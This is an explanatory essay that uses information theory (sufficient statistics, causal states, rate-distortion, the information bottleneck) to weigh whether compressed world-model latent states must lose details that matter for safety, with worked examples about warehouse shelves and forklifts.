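# Must a compressed world model discard details that later turn out to matter for safety?

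## World models, compression and the argument in four premises

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually given the actions of an agent in it. A robot with a world model can predict the results of different sequences of movements before it moves, and reject those it predicts will end badly. Control engineers have planned with predictive models since the 1950s. More recently, neural networks have learned these models from data, often from raw video.

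Many world models predict changes in a compressed internal description rather than in camera images. An encoder turns the observations, X, into this description, called the latent state, Z, and prediction and planning then run on Z. They cannot distinguish two situations with the same Z. Compression saves a lot of computation, but the encoder may erase a difference that later decides whether somebody gets hurt. A short argument from information theory seems to show that such a loss is unavoidable. The argument has four premises and two possible conclusions, one weak and one strong, which are easy to confuse.

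### Why designers want the encoder to drop detail

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued for dropping detail in his position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Nobody can predict some details for long, such as the texture of a carpet, leaves moving in the wind or ripples on a pond. A model that has to forecast every pixel of every future frame spends enormous resources on these details and still gets them wrong. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, Dawid and LeCun (2023) explain that a network that must predict a single picture of the future learns to output the average of all the possible pictures, which is a blur.

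Other details have no bearing on the task. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver, who needs to anticipate the other cars but can ignore the exact position of each leaf beside the road. How much detail is worth keeping also depends on how far ahead the model has to predict. LeCun points out that a driver can predict the car's path over the next few seconds from the steering wheel and pedals. Traffic lights and pedestrians make the path unpredictable over a whole journey, but the driver can still estimate when the car will arrive.

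LeCun proposes the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns to predict a latent code for the next observation rather than its pixels. Given a clip of a car nearing a fork in the road, a JEPA might predict the car's later position, heading and speed, and leave out the trees beside the road. One encoder maps the present clip to a code, another maps the following clip to a code, and a predictor computes the second code from the first. The predictor can also use a small auxiliary variable to represent what the present clip doesn't determine, such as whether the car turns left or right. The training error is the distance between the predicted code and the actual one.

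A network could bring that error to zero by giving every clip the same code. LeCun therefore adds training objectives that push each code to be as informative as possible about its clip and the auxiliary variable to carry as little information as possible. Training then has to balance how completely a code describes its clip against how easily the code can be predicted.

An invariance is a difference between situations that does not change the encoder's latent state. If shifting the foliage leaves the latent state the same, the encoder is invariant to that shift. A fiber is the set of all situations that the encoder maps to one latent state, such as every view of the same car on the same stretch of road, however the foliage moves. LeCun does not use the word "fiber", but he describes the most informative encoder as the one that makes the sets of inputs sharing a latent state as small as possible.

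Current practice follows this recipe closely. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained a 15-million-parameter JEPA from pixels in a few hours on a single graphics processor. The encoder maps each video frame to one short vector, and the predictor computes the next vector from recent ones and the agent's action. The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the predicted and actual next vectors. The second is a penalty that pushes the vectors, taken together, towards a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, so that the encoder cannot give every frame the same vector. The training data are recorded frames and actions, with no rewards or task descriptions.

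To plan, the system encodes the current frame and a picture of the goal as vectors, uses the predictor to simulate many candidate action sequences, and picks the one whose final predicted vector is closest to the goal vector. The agent carries out the first few actions and then plans again from a new frame. Maes and colleagues report that their encoder uses about 200 times fewer tokens (the units a transformer network processes) than DINO-WM, which relies on a large pretrained image encoder, and that planning runs up to 48 times faster. But the planner compares only vectors, so two outcomes with the same vector get the same score even if one of them is a crash.

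### Measuring what the latent state keeps

The entropy of a variable, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures in bits how uncertain its value is on average. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(A|B) is the uncertainty about A that remains, on average, for someone who knows B. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

The mutual information between A and B is the average number of bits you learn about A from knowing B, which equals the average number you learn about B from knowing A. For example, learning whether a fair die shows an odd or even number cuts the possibilities from six to three, which gives log₂ 6 − log₂ 3 = 1 bit.

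Write Y for the part of the future that the latent state should predict. The encoder works from the observations and has no other access to Y, so the three variables form a chain, Y – X – Z: for someone who already knows X, learning Z adds nothing about Y. For every such chain the data-processing inequality holds:

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

Processing the observations cannot create information about the future. The proof is short. Expand, in two ways, the information that X and Z jointly give about Y:

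I(X,Z;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(Z;Y|X) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z)

The term I(Z;Y|X) is zero because of the chain, which leaves

I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y|Z) ≥ 0

The right-hand side counts the bits about Y that the encoder dropped, which are the bits that someone who already has Z could still learn from the observations. It is zero when Z is a sufficient statistic (a summary that keeps all the information X contains about Y), so the inequality alone does not prove that any encoder loses information about Y.

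### Eight shelves and four premises

Suppose a robot drives past eight loaded shelves in a warehouse. Each shelf independently has a 50% chance of being cracked, and a cracked shelf will later drop its load. The robot's camera picks up every crack, but its latent state holds only five bits.

Let Y be the list of shelves that will drop their loads. There are 2⁸ = 256 equally likely lists, so Y has 8 bits of entropy, and because the cracks are all visible, I(X;Y) is also 8 bits. The latent state can take only 2⁵ = 32 values, so the encoder has to fit 256 crack patterns into 32 fibers, an average of eight per fiber. Whatever the encoding, someone who reads only the latent state can give at most 32 different answers, and so names the right pattern at most one time in eight.

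The general argument has the same shape:

1. Compression: the latent state carries less information than the observations, I(X;Z) < H(X).
2. Shortfall: the capacity of the latent state, meaning the largest number of bits it can carry about the observations, is below what a full summary of the future needs.
3. Selection: the training target and the data decide which details the encoder keeps, and they do not mention the unforeseen hazard (a way of coming to harm that appears in neither the training target nor the safety labels).
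4. No recovery: nothing that reads only the latent state can restore what the encoder dropped.

There is little doubt that systems like LeWorldModel compress their inputs. A vector of 192 numbers, the internal width of its encoder, takes up 6,144 bits at 32-bit precision, while an uncompressed colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes up about 1.2 million. But a small Z does little to show that information about Y is lost. If the warehouse camera also records ten thousand bits of paint texture, a latent state of eight bits, one for each shelf, would discard nearly all of the recorded detail but keep all the information about Y.

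So the argument depends much more heavily on the shortfall premise, which strictly already implies compression. The premise is true whenever the capacity is smaller than I(X;Y), as when the capacity is five bits and I(X;Y) is eight. In other cases, its plausibility depends on what Y covers. If Y is the entire future of a real building, a compact vector looks far too small, though I(X;Y) is hard to estimate. If Y is the position of three boxes over the next two seconds, the premise may well be false.

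The selection premise should also include architecture, because LeCun notes that the design of the encoder and the predictor helps determine what the system represents. This hardly helps preserve information about the hazard, since the architecture doesn't refer to it either. LeCun would steer the encoder by adding prediction heads, extra outputs that learn to predict variables designers know to be relevant. A head for cracks would help the warehouse robot, but designers would first have to identify cracks as relevant. The encoder may still keep information about a hazard that the target leaves out, if that information helps it predict something else. For example, if cracked shelves sag slightly from one frame to the next, the crack helps predict the next frame.

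The no-recovery premise follows from applying the data-processing inequality a second time. Let W be anything computed from Z, such as a forecast, a plan or an alarm. The chain becomes Y – X – Z – W, so I(W;Y) ≤ I(Z;Y). A larger predictor or a longer search therefore cannot recover information about Y that Z lacks. For example, LeCun's architecture includes a hard-wired cost module that should register pain, or closeness to fire. Its input is the state of the world as the perception module estimates it or the world model predicts it. If perception has left the fire out, the cost module cannot react to it.

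Because of the word "only", this premise does not cover a system that also has a second camera with its own alarm or a store of raw frames. New observations are a partial exception. LeWorldModel replans from a new frame every few steps, which brings in new information, but every frame passes through the same encoder.

The compression, shortfall and no-recovery premises imply the weak conclusion that the latent state loses some detail that bears on the future, I(Z;Y) < I(X;Y), and that no later step recovers it. For the shelves, the loss is at least 8 − 5 = 3 bits. The weak conclusion does not imply harm, since the robot would lose the same three bits if the shelves held cushions, and that loss would be harmless.

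The strong conclusion is that no learned invariance is safe against every unforeseen hazard. For any difference that a trained encoder ignores, some possible hazard depends on that difference. This conclusion involves selection, and it differs in kind from the weak one, which compares two quantities for one stated Y. The strong conclusion covers all invariances and all hazards, including hazards outside any Y that a designer wrote down. If the robot is given eight bits, one for each crack, the weak conclusion is false for the shelves. The strong conclusion is unaffected, because the encoder still ignores the paint, which might turn out to be flammable. Proving the weak conclusion doesn't establish the strong one either, since the loss of three bits about cracks doesn't show whether it is safe to ignore paint.

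### How a survey of world-model safety puts it

A more guarded version of this worry appears in the safety literature. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw on 163 works in their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, from a literature search running through September 2026. They accept that a latent state cannot keep every detail of an observation history. In their view, compression fails on safety once the model can no longer foresee a hazard because of what the encoder dropped, and this can happen while the latent state still supports a good average reward or an accurate reconstruction of the image. They distinguish this from a gap in the training data, since the data may well contain the signal that the encoder fails to carry forward. In their hypothetical example, a robot's internal state loses the location of an obstacle hidden from view, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner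 takes it, leaving too little time to stop.

Wang and colleagues also distinguish a state that is good enough for a task from one that is good enough for safety. Two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable that the agent needs in order to act safely. The risk varies with the design. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learns only what helps it to search for high reward, so its latent state may leave out facts that matter for safety. In models of the Dreamer family, which plan or learn behaviour in a compact latent state, the bigger problem is that outsiders cannot easily check what the state has kept. These points explain when losing information would be a failure, but they do not imply that every compressed state must lose information about a hazard.

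Wang and colleagues' survey grades evidence by directness, not quality, from E1 (experiments on a learned world model itself) to E4 (background and analogy). Their evidence on the loss of safety-relevant information through compression comes from two E1 sources, RePo and Policy-shaped Prediction, which report that irrelevant visual variation can impair agents that learn from a visual world model. This is direct evidence that the training objective can differ from what control requires, but the experiments measured task scores, not injuries or near misses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments do not establish which latent features encode a physical hazard in unconstrained deployment. They add that a feature being irrelevant to reward is not evidence that it is irrelevant to safety. The minimum evidence they ask for about a latent state is probes of its contents, a measure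 of how many hazards it retains, and interventions on the state itself.

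## Sufficient statistics: when compression loses nothing

The weak conclusion depends on the shortfall premise, which is that the latent state has too little capacity for a full summary of the future. Statisticians define a full summary precisely, and for some targets such a summary is tiny. An encoder can then discard most of its input without losing any information about the target.

A summary Z of the observations X is a sufficient statistic for a target Y if

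I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y)

This is the case of equality in the data-processing inequality.

Suppose somebody tosses a coin ten times to estimate its bias, the probability θ that it lands heads. A particular sequence with k heads has probability θᵏ(1 − θ)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, which does not depend on the order of the tosses. Any two sequences with seven heads are equally probable whatever the bias is, so they provide the same evidence about it. The number of heads is therefore sufficient for estimating the bias. It is also sufficient for predicting later tosses, because the earlier tosses help predict them only by providing information about the bias.

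If every bias is equally likely at the outset, the eleven possible counts are equally likely too, and the count has an entropy of log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits. The full sequence has about 8.4 bits, so replacing it with the count discards about five bits, none of which carries information about the bias.

The pair of head counts for the first five tosses and the last five is also sufficient, as is the whole sequence, but both take more bits than necessary. A minimal sufficient statistic is the coarsest sufficient statistic, and it is a function of every other one. The total count meets this definition, and can be computed from the two half-counts by adding them. An encoder that put different totals in one fiber would lose information. For example, three heads suggest a coin that favours tails, while seven suggest one that favours heads.

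### Sufficient for which target?

A summary that is sufficient for one target may not be sufficient for another. If the person suspects somebody swapped the coin after the fifth toss, the total number of heads is no longer enough, because seven heads could mean five before the swap and two after, or two before and five after.

The same thing happens with the eight warehouse shelves and the robot's five-bit latent state, which can take 32 values. If the shelves carry equal loads and the owner only wants to know the total damage, the number of cracked shelves is sufficient, and it has nine possible values. Now suppose the shelves stand in two aisles of four and the robot has to choose an aisle. A total of four could mean that every shelf in the left aisle will fall, or every shelf in the right, so the robot needs a separate count for each aisle. The two counts have 5 × 5 = 25 possible combinations,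 which still fit in five bits.

| Target | Minimal sufficient statistic | Possible values | Entropy | Fits in five bits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total damage | Number of cracked shelves | 9 | 2.5 bits | Yes |
| Damage in each aisle | Number of cracked shelves in each aisle | 25 | 4.1 bits | Yes |
| Which shelves will fall | Full list of cracked shelves | 256 | 8 bits | No |

The shortfall premise is true only for the bottom row, although all three rows have the same shelves, camera and latent state.

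An encoder trained only on total damage could therefore meet its training objective perfectly and still leave the robot unable to choose an aisle. It would need only nine of its 32 values, so it would have room for the aisle counts, but training would not reward it for keeping them. Extra capacity would not fix this failure, because it comes from the choice of training target.

### Taking the whole future as the target

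A designer who cannot tell which target will matter might cover them all by making the latent state summarise everything the observations reveal about the future. The minimal sufficient statistic for the future comes from computational mechanics, which studies how processes store information. The overview *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* credits James Crutchfield and Karl Young with an effective procedure for finding it. A decade after their work, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved in *Computational Mechanics* that the resulting statistic is minimal and, in effect, unique.

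The construction puts two pasts in the same group if they give the same probabilities for every possible future, of every length. Each group is called a causal state, where "causal" means only that one kind of event regularly follows another. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) still uses this grouping.

A simple example is a packing machine that either runs or jams in each minute. A technician clears every jam, so the machine always runs in the next minute. After a minute of normal running, it jams with probability one half. A year's log of this machine contains about 350,000 bits. But all pasts that end in a jam give the same probabilities for the future, and all pasts that end in a normal minute share a different set of probabilities. The machine therefore has only two causal states, and knowing whether it just jammed is as useful for predicting its future as having the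 whole log.

Causal states are sufficient. All the pasts grouped into one state lead to the same forecast, so learning which of them occurred cannot improve it.

The causal states are also minimal, which can be proved by contradiction. Suppose another grouping of pasts allows forecasts as good as those from the full past, but one of its groups mixes pasts from two causal states. Someone who knows only the group has to average two different forecasts, and the average of two different probability distributions is always more uncertain than the two are on average. The grouping therefore gives worse forecasts than the full past, which contradicts the assumption. For the packing machine, the uncertainty about the next minute is 0 bits after a jam and 1 bit after a normal minute, or 0.67 bits on average, since a third of all minutes are jams. A forecaster who doesn't know whether the last minute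 was a jam faces 0.92 bits.

So each of the rival's groups must lie inside a single causal state, which means the group determines the causal state. A variable has at least as much entropy as anything computed from it, so the rival needs at least as many bits as the causal states do.

Shalizi and Crutchfield define the statistical complexity of a process as the entropy of its causal states. For the packing machine, this is 0.92 bits. A world model must discard some information about the future only if the capacity of its latent state is smaller than the statistical complexity. If the latent state has a separate value for each causal state, the model need not lose any of this information.

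Statistical complexity is never smaller than I(X;Y), the mutual information between past and future, and it can be much larger. The packing machine's past contains only 0.25 bits of information about its future, but a forecaster has to store 0.92 bits to keep all of that information. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the two quantities are equal only when the future eventually reveals which causal state the process was in. The packing machine doesn't meet this condition, because a normal minute can follow either a jam or another normal minute. A latent state with more capacity than I(X;Y) can therefore still lose information about the future. For this machine, a latent state limited to half a bit would have twice the capacity of I(X;Y) and would still lose some of that information.

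A latent state that held the full causal state would be a strong safeguard. It would be sufficient for anything that later shows up in the observations, including hazards that nobody had named and tasks that somebody chose after training. But there are several qualifications:

- "The whole future" means the future of the chosen observations. *What Is a Macrostate?* describes causal states as the coarsest grouping that still predicts those observables optimally. If the robot has only a camera, the causal states say nothing about a gas leak that never changes the picture.
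- The theorems concern a process that nobody steers. A robot's latent state has to separate two pasts if any sequence of actions would lead to different futures, even a sequence the robot rarely tries. This can only add causal states.
- Histories with probability zero don't count. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that a rival can match the causal states in accuracy and size and still group such histories differently. A state can therefore be sufficient for the training distribution and put a situation that never occurs there in any fiber at all.

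Predicting the whole future of a camera stream also uses capacity on details that most designers would drop. A scratch on a box will still be there in the next frame, so it helps predict that frame. The forum post *Rationalists are missing a core piece for agent-like structure* makes this point about videos of moving cubes, where a handful of numbers describes the motion but scratches and complicated lighting may account for more of the information. Causal states discard noise that leaves no trace in the future but keep any mark that lasts, however trivial, so their entropy is large for almost any real video.

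### Five bits for eight shelves

Each of the shelves' 256 crack patterns leads to a different list of falling loads, so each pattern is its own causal state. The patterns are equally likely, so the statistical complexity is eight bits, three more than the latent state can hold.

A safety engineer would find it more useful to know how often the robot will be wrong about a shelf than to have a figure of three bits. The error rates below are an original calculation from standard information theory and don't come from the works discussed here.

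The obvious scheme records five shelves exactly and guesses the other three. Each guess is wrong half the time, so on average the robot gets 1.5 of the eight shelves wrong, an error rate of 18.75%.

The robot can do better by spreading the errors. A Hamming code for seven shelves is a set of 16 patterns chosen so that each of the 128 possible patterns either belongs to the set or differs from exactly one member at a single shelf. The encoder uses four bits to record the nearest member and the fifth bit to record the eighth shelf exactly. Of the 128 patterns, 16 are recovered exactly and 112 have one shelf wrong, so the average error is 7/8 of a shelf, or 10.9% of the eight.

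No five-bit scheme for a single set of eight shelves can beat this. With only 32 possible answers, the robot gets the full list right at most one time in eight. The rest of the time it gets at least one shelf wrong, so it averages at least 7/8 of a wrong shelf per set.

A more general limit comes from rate-distortion theory, which relates the number of bits kept to the smallest achievable error. If the robot is wrong about a shelf with probability D, its remaining uncertainty about that shelf is at most

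h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D)

The robot has at least three bits of uncertainty left about the eight shelves, or 0.375 bits per shelf. Solving h(D) = 0.375 gives D ≈ 0.072, so the average error rate cannot fall below about 7.2%. To get close to that limit, the robot would have to encode many sets of shelves together, at five bits per set.

Both schemes lose three bits of information. If the robot records five shelves exactly, it knows which of those five are sound and can avoid the three it knows nothing about. If it uses the Hamming code, it makes fewer errors, but it could be wrong about any one of seven shelves, each with a probability of one in eight. A robot that is free to choose its route may therefore be safer with the scheme that has the higher error rate, so the number of lost bits and the average error are not enough to determine how dangerous the loss is.

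### Does the real world exceed every capacity?

The shelves have a statistical complexity of eight bits by assumption. Applying the shortfall premise to a real environment requires some reason to think that predicting the future always takes more bits than the latent state has.

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, supply one possible reason. They study predictive information, the mutual information between the past of a data stream and its future, and ask how it grows as the past gets longer. They write the entropy of a stretch of length T as

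S(T) = S₀T + S₁(T)

where S₀T grows in proportion to time and S₁(T) grows more slowly. The information that a past of length T gives about a future of length T′ is S(T) + S(T′) − S(T + T′). The parts proportional to time cancel, and when the future is very long only S₁(T) remains.

Because S₁(T) grows more slowly than T, predictive information becomes a vanishing share of the data an observer collects. This supports compression, since most of what a camera records over a long period is of no use for prediction. The total amount of predictive information can still grow, however, and whether it grows without limit depends on the process.

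Bialek and colleagues simulate three chains of a billion magnetic spins, each pointing up or down, to show how predictive information can depend on the length of the observed stretch. In one chain, only neighbouring spins interact, always with the same strength, so only the last spin helps to predict the next one, and predictive information stays constant. In another, the strength of the interaction changes every 400,000 spins. A longer stretch then gives a better estimate of the current strength, and predictive information grows with the logarithm of the length. In the third, distant spins interact too, so there are many strengths to learn, and predictive information grows faster, as a power of the length.

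If a process has K unknown parameters, Bialek and colleagues show that predictive information after N observations grows as

(K/2) log₂ N bits

so every fourfold increase in the data adds about one bit per parameter. The coin with unknown bias has K = 1, and even this simple process eventually exceeds any fixed capacity. A five-bit latent state can store the exact number of heads for up to 31 tosses. After that it has to round.

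The rounding hardly matters. With 32 values, the state can still specify the bias to within about two percentage points, and it loses only the finer decimal places. So if predictive information grows without limit, the weak conclusion is true for every fixed capacity, but the loss may be trivial. Anyone who claims the loss is worrying would have to show that the missing bits affect something people care about.

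Bialek and colleagues think the data reaching our senses probably has unlimited predictive information, but they say so in a footnote and offer no measurement. Their best empirical hint comes from language. Claude Shannon asked native speakers to guess the next letter of a text, and Wolfgang Hilberg's later reanalysis of his data found a component of the entropy that grows roughly with the square root of the text's length. At that rate, a text four times as long carries twice as much predictive information. This is suggestive, but it is evidence about written English rather than about buildings or roads.

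Bialek and colleagues also write that in general no compression can preserve all predictive information, except where sufficient statistics exist. This is consistent with Shalizi and Crutchfield's result that causal states are always sufficient, because causal states compress the past only when different pasts share a state. In a messy process, perhaps no two pasts give exactly the same probabilities for the future, so each past is its own causal state and the grouping compresses nothing. Any real compression of such a process has to merge pasts with slightly different futures, and the information bottleneck describes the best available trade-offs between compression and prediction.

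Another reason for caution in applying these results to a latent state is that much of the growing predictive information concerns fixed rules, such as the strength of an interaction or the bias of a coin. A trained world model can use its weights to store rules that hold everywhere, and LeWorldModel has 15 million weights. The latent state only has to carry what differs from one situation to the next, but this can still be a lot. Suppose a robot enters an unfamiliar building with a thousand unknown quantities, such as the friction of each stretch of floor, and learns them from a million observations. The formula gives roughly (1,000/2) × log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 10,000 bits, more than the 6,144 bits in LeWorldModel's vector.

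### The big world hypothesis

The reinforcement learning (training agents through reward) researchers Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton make a broader claim, the big world hypothesis. According to the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's notice of a talk by Javed (Amii, 2023), the hypothesis is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and the agent cannot represent the best policy or the exact value of each situation. If this is right, agents facing these problems will always have to approximate.

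*The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* argues that an agent inside its environment remains constrained no matter how much capacity it has, and treats its position as equivalent to facing an infinite number of possible states. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded World-Models* gives a simple version of the problem. A model of the environment in every detail would have to include the agent itself, and that part of the model alone would have to be as big as the whole agent.

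These arguments make it very plausible that no agent can hold a complete description of its world, but a sufficient statistic can be much smaller than a complete description. The packing machine contains an enormous number of atoms, yet 0.92 bits capture all the information in its log about future jams. Deriving the shortfall premise from the size of the world also requires showing that the agent's observations carry more information about the target than its latent state can hold. The big world hypothesis includes no figure for this, and it covers only "many" problems.

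A small agent also need not perform much worse than a large one. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh quote the hypothesis alongside a theorem by Dong and colleagues (2022) about a learning algorithm for small agents. The theorem bounds how much worse such an agent performs than the best unbounded one, in terms of the agent's size and the environment's complexity. A bound on overall performance is somewhat reassuring, but it can still allow a rare disaster.

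In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed and Sutton argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that agents must keep updating their approximations of it. An agent that does this can use its limited capacity for whatever matters in its current surroundings, but it has to notice that something matters before it can make room for it.

### Bounded tasks in bounded settings

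The best reply to the shortfall premise is that engineers rarely need to predict everything about the world's future. They can limit the target, the setting and the time horizon, and each limit can make the sufficient statistic smaller.

Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that causal states are minimal only for predicting futures of every length. If two pasts give the same probabilities for the next ten seconds and give different probabilities only after that, a model that predicts ten seconds ahead can merge them without losing accuracy. *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* calls the resulting groups "truncated causal states" and states that they are the smallest summary that predicts optimally over the chosen horizon.

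Compression is also easier in restricted settings. If the next observation depends only on the current one, as in a Markov process, Bialek and colleagues show that predictive information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of accessible states, no matter how long the system is observed. A system with a million states therefore has at most 20 bits of predictive information.

The requirement can be small, as a rough calculation for three boxes sliding on a table one metre square shows. Recording a coordinate to the nearest millimetre takes about ten bits, and recording an angle to the nearest degree takes about 8.5. Each box has two position coordinates and an angle, plus the speeds at which these change. If the speeds need similar precision, each box takes about 57 bits, and all three take about 170. LeWorldModel's vector can hold 36 times as much, so the shortfall premise is probably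 false for predicting where the boxes will be over the next two seconds. Predicting further ahead takes more bits, because every collision magnifies small errors and the starting values must therefore be more precise.

The 170 bits are sufficient only for the motion of the boxes. They don't record whether a box is leaking acid. A variable for leaks would probably still fit, but a designer has to think of it first, as with the prediction head for cracks.

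The check is hard for an open environment such as a hospital or a city street. Shalizi and Crutchfield assume exact knowledge of the probabilities of observation sequences of every length, and nobody has that for a street. Even there, predicting a short list of collisions over the next few seconds may take few enough bits to fit in the model.

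## The information bottleneck: which details are dropped first

A latent state that is too small to be a sufficient statistic must lose some information about its target. According to the selection premise, the training target and the data determine which information is lost, and neither specifies the unforeseen hazard. The information bottleneck treats this choice as an optimisation problem, which theorists have solved exactly in a few cases. Those solutions first discard details that predict the target only weakly, and they can retain rare details that predict it reliably.

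### Putting a price on detail

Rate-distortion theory, the source of the 7.2% limit for the shelves, requires somebody to define how bad each error is. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, object that this definition already determines which features of a signal count, and that often nobody knows the right definition. They propose instead naming a second variable, Y, and treating a feature of the signal, X, as relevant to the extent that it helps predict Y. If X is a recording of speech, a good summary keeps the words and drops the sound of the voice when Y is the transcript, but has to keep the voice when Y is the speaker's identity.

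The best encoder, in their sense, is the one that minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

The information bottleneck penalizes I(X;Z), the number of bits the latent state keeps about the observations, and rewards I(Z;Y), the number of bits it keeps about the target. The designer chooses β, the weight on each bit about the target. At β = 10, gaining one bit about the target justifies keeping up to ten bits about the observations.

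At β = 0 the target has no weight, so the best encoder gives every observation the same latent state. This encoder remains optimal up to β = 1, because each bit kept about the observations gives at most one bit about the target. Above 1, some details begin to add enough information about the target to outweigh the penalty for keeping them, and as β grows without limit the encoder keeps finer and finer detail.

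A curve shows this trade-off by plotting the most bits an encoder can keep about the target against the number of bits it keeps about the observations. The curve is steepest at the start and can only flatten from there. Where it is smooth, its slope at the point that β selects is 1/β. At β = 10, the encoder therefore stops adding detail once another bit about the observations would bring less than a tenth of a bit about the target. Tishby and colleagues write that there is "no single right solution for the tradeoff", so the designer has to choose β.

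They also derive a formula for the best encoder. It gives observation x the latent state z with probability

p(z|x) = p(z) exp(−β D(x,z)) / N(x)

where N(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. D(x,z) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the forecast of Y from z alone departs from the forecast of Y from x. Two observations are likely to end up in the same latent state if they lead to similar forecasts. It makes no difference how similar they look or what is at stake. The forecast from z itself depends on the encoder, so Tishby and colleagues solve the equations by repeated approximation. They prove that this procedure converges but, as *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* points out, they don't address how quickly.

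For this idealised encoder, the selection premise is true almost by definition. Apart from ties, β and the joint probabilities of X and Y determine everything the encoder keeps. A hazard that isn't part of Y can influence the encoder only through its correlation with something in Y.

As β grows, the penalty for retaining information matters less and less, and the best encoder approaches one that keeps all the available information about Y. Among the encoders that do so, the penalty favors the one that retains the least information overall, which is a minimal sufficient statistic. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in machine learning, explains that Tishby and colleagues introduced the bottleneck because most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic. Grouping observations by equal forecasts, as causal states do, always produces one in principle,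 but it may leave every observation in its own group. The bottleneck also allows summaries that are only approximately sufficient.

With a small latent state, I(Z;Y) may never reach I(X;Y). *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) explains that I(Z;Y) eventually stops rising either because it has reached I(X;Y) or because the latent state has too few possible values. The second reason applies to the five-bit robot with eight shelves.

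### Weakly predictive features go first

Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005), in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, solved the problem for quantities that follow bell curves and depend on each other linearly. In this case the correlation ρ, which is 0 for unrelated quantities and 1 (or −1) for a perfect straight-line relation, captures everything that one quantity reveals about another. A feature whose correlation with the future is ρ enters the latent state only when

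β > 1/ρ²

A short calculation shows why. Suppose the encoder stores a noisy copy Z of a feature X, and let s be the squared correlation between the copy and the feature. A copy with s = 0 is pure noise, and a copy with s close to 1 is nearly exact. The cost and the benefit are then

I(X;Z) = −½ log₂(1 − s)

I(Z;Y) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²s)

When s is tiny, the copy provides ρ² bits of information about the target for each bit it stores. This ratio falls as s grows, so no copy is worth keeping unless βρ² is greater than 1.

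A hypothetical robot measures the speed of a forklift, the dampness of the floor and the hum of a ceiling fan. The forklift's speed has a correlation of 0.9 with its position a few seconds later. Dampness has a correlation of 0.5 with how much the robot's wheels slip, and the hum has a correlation of 0.1 with the temperature of the fan's motor next week. The measurements are independent and predict separate things. The numbers below are original calculations using the formulas of Chechik and colleagues, for an encoder with β = 10.

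| Feature | ρ | Threshold for β | Bits available about the future | Bits kept about the future | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forklift speed | 0.9 | 1.23 | 1.20 | 1.12 | 2.63 |
| Floor dampness | 0.5 | 4 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Fan hum | 0.1 | 100 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |

The encoder keeps 94% of the information about the future in the forklift's speed and 63% of that in dampness. It drops the hum completely, and no later step can recover it. As β rose above the threshold, the encoder would gradually keep more of the hum. At β = 200, for example, it would use half a bit on the hum and gain 0.004 bits about the motor.

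Losses as small as 0.007 bits can add up. If the building contained a thousand fans, each with its own motor and hum, the hums together would carry about seven bits about the future, five times as much as speed and dampness combined. At β = 10 the encoder would still drop every hum. The total loss therefore depends on how the information is spread out, and it is greatest when the future depends on many faint, separate signs.

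An encoder can keep faint signs of the same event at a lower β by combining them. Chechik and colleagues illustrate this with two independent features that have correlations of 0.1 and 0.2 with a single future quantity. Alone, the features would have thresholds of 100 and 25. Their best combination has a squared correlation of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 and a threshold of 20. At β = 15 the best encoder ignores both features, while at β = 100 it keeps the combination. By the same arithmetic, 25 independent signs with correlations of 0.1 would be as good as one sign with a correlation of 0.5. If a fan gave 25 such signs of overheating, the encoder with β = 10 would keep their combination.

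### Thresholds in trained networks

Few real observations follow bell curves. *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (Wu, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) examines when an encoder learns anything, for any distribution. A dataset is learnable at a given β if some encoder scores better than one that ignores the observations. Each dataset has a threshold β₀, equal to one divided by the steepest slope of its trade-off curve. Below this threshold, the best encoder keeps no information about the observations.

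They tested this on pictures of handwritten zeros and ones, after changing 20% of the labels at random. Because of the wrong labels, even someone who sees the digit perfectly cannot always predict its label. Networks trained with an approximate version of the bottleneck objective did no better than guessing when β was below 3.25, and their accuracy rose sharply just above that value. With very noisy labels, the threshold could be as high as about 500.

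The 1/ρ² rule gives a similar threshold of about 2.8, since a digit and its partly random label have a correlation of 0.6 (again an original calculation). Networks trained with β between 2.8 and 3.25 therefore learned nothing, although an ideal encoder would have learned something. The approximations in training may explain the gap. Wu and colleagues also found that small networks needed a larger β than big ones, because a network with too little capacity treats part of a real pattern as noise. In a test on colour photographs with 20% wrong labels, they predicted a threshold of 1.0483 and observed almost exactly that.

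To estimate β₀, they look for a group of observations, Ω, that makes this ratio as small as possible:

(1/p(Ω) − 1) / (E[p(y|Ω)/p(y)] − 1)

Here p(Ω) is how common the group is, E is the average over the outcomes that follow it, and p(y|Ω)/p(y) is how many times more likely the outcome y is within the group than overall. A group lowers the threshold if it is large, its outcome is nearly certain, and that outcome is unusual elsewhere. Wu and colleagues suggest that a dataset may have several thresholds. In their hypothetical example, the encoder first learns a small group whose outcome is confidently predicted and is the least common in the data. Learning then levels off until β is large enough for the encoder to learn the rest.

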